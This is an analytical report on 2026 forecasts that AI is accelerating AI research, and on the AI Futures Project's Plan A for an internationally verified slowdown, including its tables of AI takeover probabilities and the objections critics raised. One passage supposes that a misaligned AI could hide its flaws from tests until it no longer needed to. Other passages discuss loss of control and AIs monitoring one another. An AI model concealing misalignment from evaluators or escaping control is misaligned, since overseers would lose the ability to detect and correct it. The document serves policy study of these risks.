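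Other causes could produce the same acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's pace. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

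Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI. The figure follows if the causes multiply, because AI then contributes a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, to a doubling, and the other causes contribute 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.15. If the causes add, AI alone gives a speedup of 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8. Starting from the measured 1.9 rather than 2 gives about 1.7 either way.

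This figure describes all AI progress, so reaching it takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. *AI 2027* attributes half of progress to algorithms and half to compute. If compute keeps its usual pace, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast to make the average 1.7. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments, which Cotra (2026) treated as equally important in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In that case, labour must speed up by a factor of 2.4 squared, or nearly six.

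Cotra's own estimate was that a full doubling of progress takes about ten times the labour speed, allowing for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra compared this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times the staff would usually help less, because ten people working in parallel rarely finish a project ten times sooner.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the forecasters were surprised. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. His median for coding uplift in August was 2, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. At that rate, coding uplift would not have reached 6 until the summer of 2027, and coding is only part of research.

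Lifland and colleagues put the new speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the size of the lead depends on the conversion. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic multiplier passes 2.4 in about January 2027, which would make the lead only two or three months. Either way, the measure that had been furthest behind in February was now ahead of the scenario.

### How the November update reached 2027

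Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Judgment about research keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each extra point of capability adds a growing amount of speedup | July or December 2027 |
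| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speedup reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The uplift method gives two dates because its starting point is uncertain. If staff reports of past speedups are accurate, the result is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, all the growth took place in twelve months, and the result is July.

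The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different settings. For the filtered model, the forecasters kept only the runs in which AI's speedup in November 2026 was close to 1.7. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it needed little further improvement to overtake the best researchers. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining runs had slower growth and the dates became later.

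Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the forecasting model is roughly right. Here it kept only runs that were very unlikely under the model, which could also mean that the model was wrong. The forecasters looked for a mistake but reached no strong conclusion. The assumption about research taste also fits badly with the 2026 tests, in which publicly released models abandoned few bad ideas and invented weak training methods. Anthropic's internal models may be better, and Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

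The six methods are also not independent, because most use METR's estimate, Anthropic's automation data or reports by Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's figures overstate the speedup, most of the dates will be too early. The range that METR considered plausible, 1.3 to 3, gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 if the 80% share is right.

### Hidden evidence and staff reports

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could say when the company had redacted something important, and its highest-level conclusions remained public. But Cotra points out that the redacted material included the reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI, so outside readers can't check the 80% figure. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

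The public part supports a wide range of answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because the earlier Anthropic scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. If 1.4 were the right total and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be 1.3.

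Staff reports are even weaker evidence. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached 12 times in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey of little use for assessing risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

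Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tested such reports by asking what else they imply. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Making every researcher seven times faster therefore multiplies progress by 7<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.9. To get the same gain from compute alone, a company would need about 11 times as much (2.9<sup>1/0.45</sup>). By this reasoning, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI models, but Tadepalli doubted that its researchers would agree.

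OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a labour speedup of only 1.3. This figure understates the total effect of AI, since GPT-5.2 was already useful. The question is still better than the emoji poll, because people have to compare AI with something they would miss.

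Tadepalli also argued that METR had not ruled out faster growth in compute for experiments, as opposed to training. A company whose researchers become more productive has reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimated that allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half. At exactly half, AI's contribution to a doubling would be 1.4 instead of 1.7. This is a serious alternative, but Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it. Chips are also scarce, so Anthropic may not have been able to buy as many as it wanted.

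A separate objection to the TED-AI forecast is that an AI that outperforms all human AI researchers might still lack data and experience in law, management or medicine. METR measured the speed of AI development, so its report gives little evidence about how long it takes to get from the SAR to an AI that is better than experts in every field.

### Google DeepMind's contrary report

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

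The two companies could both be right if Anthropic had better internal models or used them more effectively. Google had seemed to fall behind in the spring, but by November its newest models were competitive again. Tadepalli took this as evidence that AI-assisted research was not yet decisive, because otherwise a company without much of it should not have been able to catch up. However, public models show only part of each company's position, and Anthropic may have kept a larger lead internally.

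In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The remark is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the situation had changed within weeks or he was counting ordinary help with code as self-improvement. The October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements, unlike the interview, but the remark makes it risky to treat Google as a clear case of no speedup.

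Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also revised their views. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After the update, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and reported that Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. In mid-2025, Patel had given even odds of a more modest milestone, AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, by 2032.

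## July to December 2026: what the forecasters want prevented, and how

On 9 July 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years later than it otherwise would. The group calls this Plan A, and it is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but tries to predict what would follow if they did.

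In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked the five harms that worry the group. He put misuse by small groups last because he thought it mostly manageable, except perhaps for biological weapons. Job losses ranked fourth, because a government has less reason to care about citizens it doesn't need as workers. World war ranked third, because superintelligence could suddenly shift the balance of power towards one country. The two worst were concentration of power, with one to three companies privately choosing the values of the AI systems that do most of the world's work, and loss of control over those systems. He thought loss of control more likely than not if the current race continued.

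Preventing one of these harms can make another worse. A single secret government project might be easier to keep safe than a race between companies, but it would give a few officials control of extremely powerful AI. Plan A proposes slowing AI development without concentrating control of it.

### Plan A step by step

In the scenario described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the US president proposes a deal in 2029, and China accepts. The first measures are crude but easy to check. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but companies can still run existing models for customers. Each side fits the other's data centres with devices that would detect new training.

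The deal relies on tracking chips because they are much harder to hide than software. Few factories make advanced AI chips, and they all depend on machines from one Dutch company. Within a year, the declarations cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, about 2,800 H100 equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. Investigators can't trace about 1% of the chips at first, but they find half of those with satellite images, leaving roughly 1.4 million H100 equivalents unaccounted for.

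That is enough for a serious secret project in 2030, but by 2034 the world total is 60 billion, about 43,000 times the missing stock. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander uses a larger hidden share, 1.5%, and reports the team's estimate that a cheating country would need more than a decade to turn that share into a decisive advantage.

Without the deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. In the scenario, research instead restarts that year under four principles:

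- **Buy time.** Countries prohibit runaway automated research, so that people have time to find and fix failures before AI systems are too capable to control.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish how they train their models, while customers' use stays private. Rivals and auditors can then spot dangerous methods, and a company can't easily train a hidden loyalty into its AI.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Because methods are public and progress is limited, dozens of companies in many countries catch up. No one has an overwhelming lead to abuse, or for others to fear.
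- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the computing power built since it began, so that they don't resume the race at a much higher speed.

To follow the last principle, the plan has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where neither could defend them against the other. If the deal failed, the US and Canada would try to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them first. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo also mentioned a simpler version, in which each country holds a switch that disables the other's new chips.

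In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable. At this level they don't yet have to trust the AI. They keep the systems in guarded data centres, read their chains of thought, and have AIs from different companies watch one another. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, and in 2040 regulators allow a careful advance to superintelligence. Kokotajlo said the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

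The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was far more modest. In it, the US government pools the country's computing power and outside researchers help one company retrain its AI, which takes a few months. The group now considers that ending the likely result of what it calls Plan C, which it describes as "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan".

### Scenario scrutiny and Plans B, C, D and S

The forecasters wrote a story instead of a policy paper because they believe most AI policy proposals fail what they call scenario scrutiny. In this test, an advocate writes a detailed, plausible account of the policy succeeding. If the advocate can't explain how one step leads to the next, the policy probably has a problem that didn't show in its summary.

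In Plan C, for example, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to companies and to China. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the US won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up, and it resumes within months. The reversibility principle also seems to come from this method. Kokotajlo explained that the first three principles on their own would leave the world with far more chips, and therefore a faster race, if the deal broke down.

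The table gives Eli Lifland's median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, of what would happen if the US attempted each plan starting in early 2029. Takeoff means the time from fully automated coding to an AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
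|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses part of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

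Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, and the authors disagree widely. For Plan C, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover at about 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%. But the estimates explain why the group recommends Plan A even though it considers that plan unlikely. If campaigning made Plan A ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely, the overall chance of avoiding takeover would rise by 0.1 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 points.

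Plan S, which is not in the table, would halt frontier development indefinitely while existing models kept running. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so regulators without expertise would be less likely to spoil it. They still prefer Plan A because they expect any deal to break down eventually, and researchers who had only today's AI to study and work with would have made less progress on alignment by then. As examples of arms control deals that ended, Alexander cites the START treaties, which lasted for decades but had lapsed by 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

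### Objections to Plan A

According to Hamamoto, Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, objected that a plan told as a story takes its assumptions for granted and seems more consistent than it is. Scenario scrutiny can expose a plan that fails even on paper, but it can't show that a plan is likely to work, because the writer can add a convenient event wherever the story needs one, such as China's acceptance in 2029. In the scenario, China has reasons to accept (it is losing the race and also fears losing control), but they only make its acceptance plausible.

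Krier also feared that governments would gain too much power in the name of transparency. The group answered that Plan A spreads power and doesn't nationalise companies, and that the US government already has strong powers over them, and transparency would make those powers visible. It later softened this reply and withdrew two of its claims. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made the related objection that if voters and officials came to fear these companies, the government might take them over. In its reply to Krier, the group explains what it recommends, but that doesn't make a takeover less likely.

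Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, called the plan's growing stock of chips "dry tinder". Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open research problems, estimates that a tenth of the compute would make takeoff about six times slower. If the same rule holds in reverse, ten times the compute would shorten a one-year takeoff to two months. The plan's answer is to destroy the new data centres, but by 2035 in the scenario, AIs and robots do about 85% of all labour by value, so this would wreck the economy. That might deter countries from breaking the deal, but it might also make leaders hesitate to carry out the threat. Larsen suggests a version of the plan that limits the number of chips in the first place, which avoids much of this problem and would be easier to enforce.

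The scenario's economic figures drew the most ridicule. Real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that this could happen outside "science fantasy". A tax on compute and robots funds payments to every American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. Alexander's post gives different figures, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The authors claim confidence only in the general picture of enormous growth. The case for slowing down doesn't require 50% growth, but public support for the deal might depend on payments of roughly this kind, since most people in the scenario lose their jobs.

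Richard Ngo, another critic, preferred to start with regulation at home, and by August the group had come to think this order might be better. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American companies' methods.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

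In their 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave most weight to a different set of harms, those from using AI in an unequal society: discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and power in the hands of a few companies. They considered a catastrophe caused by misaligned superintelligence speculative, and warned that drastic measures against it could make these other harms worse.

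They use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on releasing model weights. They object that such limits are hard to enforce, because the cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling. Limits that did work would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw or one successful attack would affect all their users at once. The few companies allowed to build them would also gain power.

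Their alternative is resilience, the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. Fake emails that trick people into revealing passwords show how this differs from regulating models. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so a rule about models will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. An email filter can check the sender, the link and thousands of similar messages. Filters also work on emails written by models that no regulator controls.

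Plan A combines the two approaches. It spreads AI to dozens of companies and opens up research, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want, but it relies on tight control of chips and a shared limit on capabilities. The approaches differ most when harm could be irreversible. Defenders can improve email filters after every failed attack, but a society can't learn from losing control of a superintelligence. Nonproliferation, however, has drawbacks from the first day, even if that danger never appears.

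In their joint essay of November 2025, the two teams still agreed on many policies. They supported transparency, audits and incident reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to build the expertise to follow the companies' work. They considered the alignment problem unsolved, and so thought nobody should let AI systems make important decisions or control critical infrastructure. Both thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. For Narayanan and Kapoor, who did not expect one, this was a precaution that required little extra effort, because the same reporting rules would also help with ordinary harms.

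### How beliefs about architecture change the priorities

Someone who thinks today's designs will soon automate research will want different policies from someone who expects a breakthrough later or slow adoption.

| Expectation | Main danger | Measures that matter more | Measures that matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's designs automate AI research soon | A company loses control, or gains too much power, within months | Limits on compute for AI research, checks on internal models, security against theft | Rules that take years to write |
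| A new design arrives suddenly, perhaps in the 2030s | A small group trains a dangerous system before anyone notices | Attention to unusual research, safety methods that don't depend on language models | Limits on today's largest models |
| Powerful AI spreads slowly | Misuse, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power | Defences, competition, help for workers, tests of reliability | A long halt, which mainly delays benefits |

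Plan A fits the first expectation best, because language models need huge data centres that inspectors can find. A sudden breakthrough could escape its controls. *AI 2027* estimated that a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 30. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> a second, so 1,000 of them could do that many in about 12 days. If a new design learned as efficiently as a person, its owner could train it with fewer than 2,800 chips, too few for Plan A's declarations to cover even after their first year. Training Agent-4 needs 4,000 times as much computation and would take the same 1,000 chips about 130 years.

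Open research might make this danger worse, since anyone could copy a published method. Plan A tries to reduce the risk by steering progress towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an idea once it has spread. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender replied that large jumps from designs using little compute have been rare, and asked why the plan would make them more common. That answer is reasonable for any single year, but less reassuring over a decade in which researchers are looking for such a design. People who expect one, like Thane Ruthenis, will find this the weakest part of the plan.

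The plan also has little to offer if progress slows. A reader on Astral Codex Ten wished for more discussion of a world where AI's ability to improve itself stalls. In that case the treaty would impose inspections and delays to prevent an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway, and the actual problems would need ordinary laws on employment, competition and safety.

Some measures help under all three expectations. One of the August proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has a horizon about a sixth as long as the newest model's. If they double every two years, its horizon is more than three quarters as long. The rule has a large effect only when progress is fast, and the AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt a rapid takeoff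 could accept it for that reason. The rule would not stop people from discovering a new design themselves.

Government expertise is useful in every case, since officials can't respond to a fast takeoff, recognise a breakthrough or regulate ordinary products well without it. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress on AGI and a registry of AI chips. The registry would make a treaty possible if timelines are short and would show who could scale up a new design later. If AI spreads slowly, the registry would be less useful, but it would also be fairly cheap. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US to use its existing talks with China to prepare verification methods, which would keep a deal possible without committing anyone to one. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* found a need for stronger cybersecurity and institutions in both its fast and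 gradual scenarios.

Forecasters' beliefs about when superintelligence will arrive also affect how much they value a delay. Taylor Lunt, who guessed around 2050, thought a delay would change nothing. That is right if people learn nothing useful in the extra years, but the case for delay is that they would do far more safety research. Lifland estimated that a race would leave time for about 200 researcher-years of safety work, and that Plan A would allow a million.

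Kokotajlo argued that a few months would not be enough. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide the problem until it no longer had to, so tests might not reveal it. Researchers would probably also have to stop and redo training several times, and those delays would add up. But he doubted that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. In Plan A, expert-level AIs do most of the work, so the halt to training in 2029 is brief and the long pause comes only in 2035, once such AIs exist. If Lunt is right about 2050, the world will get more than 20 extra years even with no treaty, but it may not have those AIs to help for most of that time. Delay also prolongs the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might reduce.

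### The call for a pause and the White House Accord

By late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The signers asked for the ability to slow development but did not propose a specific pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

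In August, the AI Futures Project made more specific proposals, including one that would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the group assumes that the safety work would add the equivalent of another 5%. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that companies should cut the share of compute they spend on AI research from around half to something like 10%. Under either proposal, AI research would get the equivalent of about a fifth of its present compute. If Larsen's estimate also holds for smaller cuts, takeoff would be about 3.5 times slower.

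The most ambitious option would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and enforce a limit, for example 1% a month. With three companies at that limit for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or 42%. The group knows this is an enormous risk compared with the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The total risk would also grow with the length of the slowdown, reaching 66% after three years, so regulators would have to tighten the monthly limit if they extended the slowdown.

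On 10 November, after forecasting that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They wanted an industry-wide pause, then an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to align such a system, that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous, and that China could probably steal the training methods and perhaps the weights.

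The call will have no effect unless companies or governments act on it, and its urgency depends on the 2027 forecast. The August proposals describe a pause in which companies stop improving even their internal models and use all their compute to serve customers. But existing models would stay in use, people could still find ways to run them more efficiently, and companies could generate training data to use when the pause ended.

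The US government has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

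Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set standards for their controls and hold board reviews in January. Both the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor had endorsed outside audits, among other measures. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

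The reported commitments don't limit how capable a model may become or how much compute a company may use to automate research. They don't require companies to publish their training methods, and they involve no Chinese company or government. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed all its own controls while its AI systems took over most of its research.
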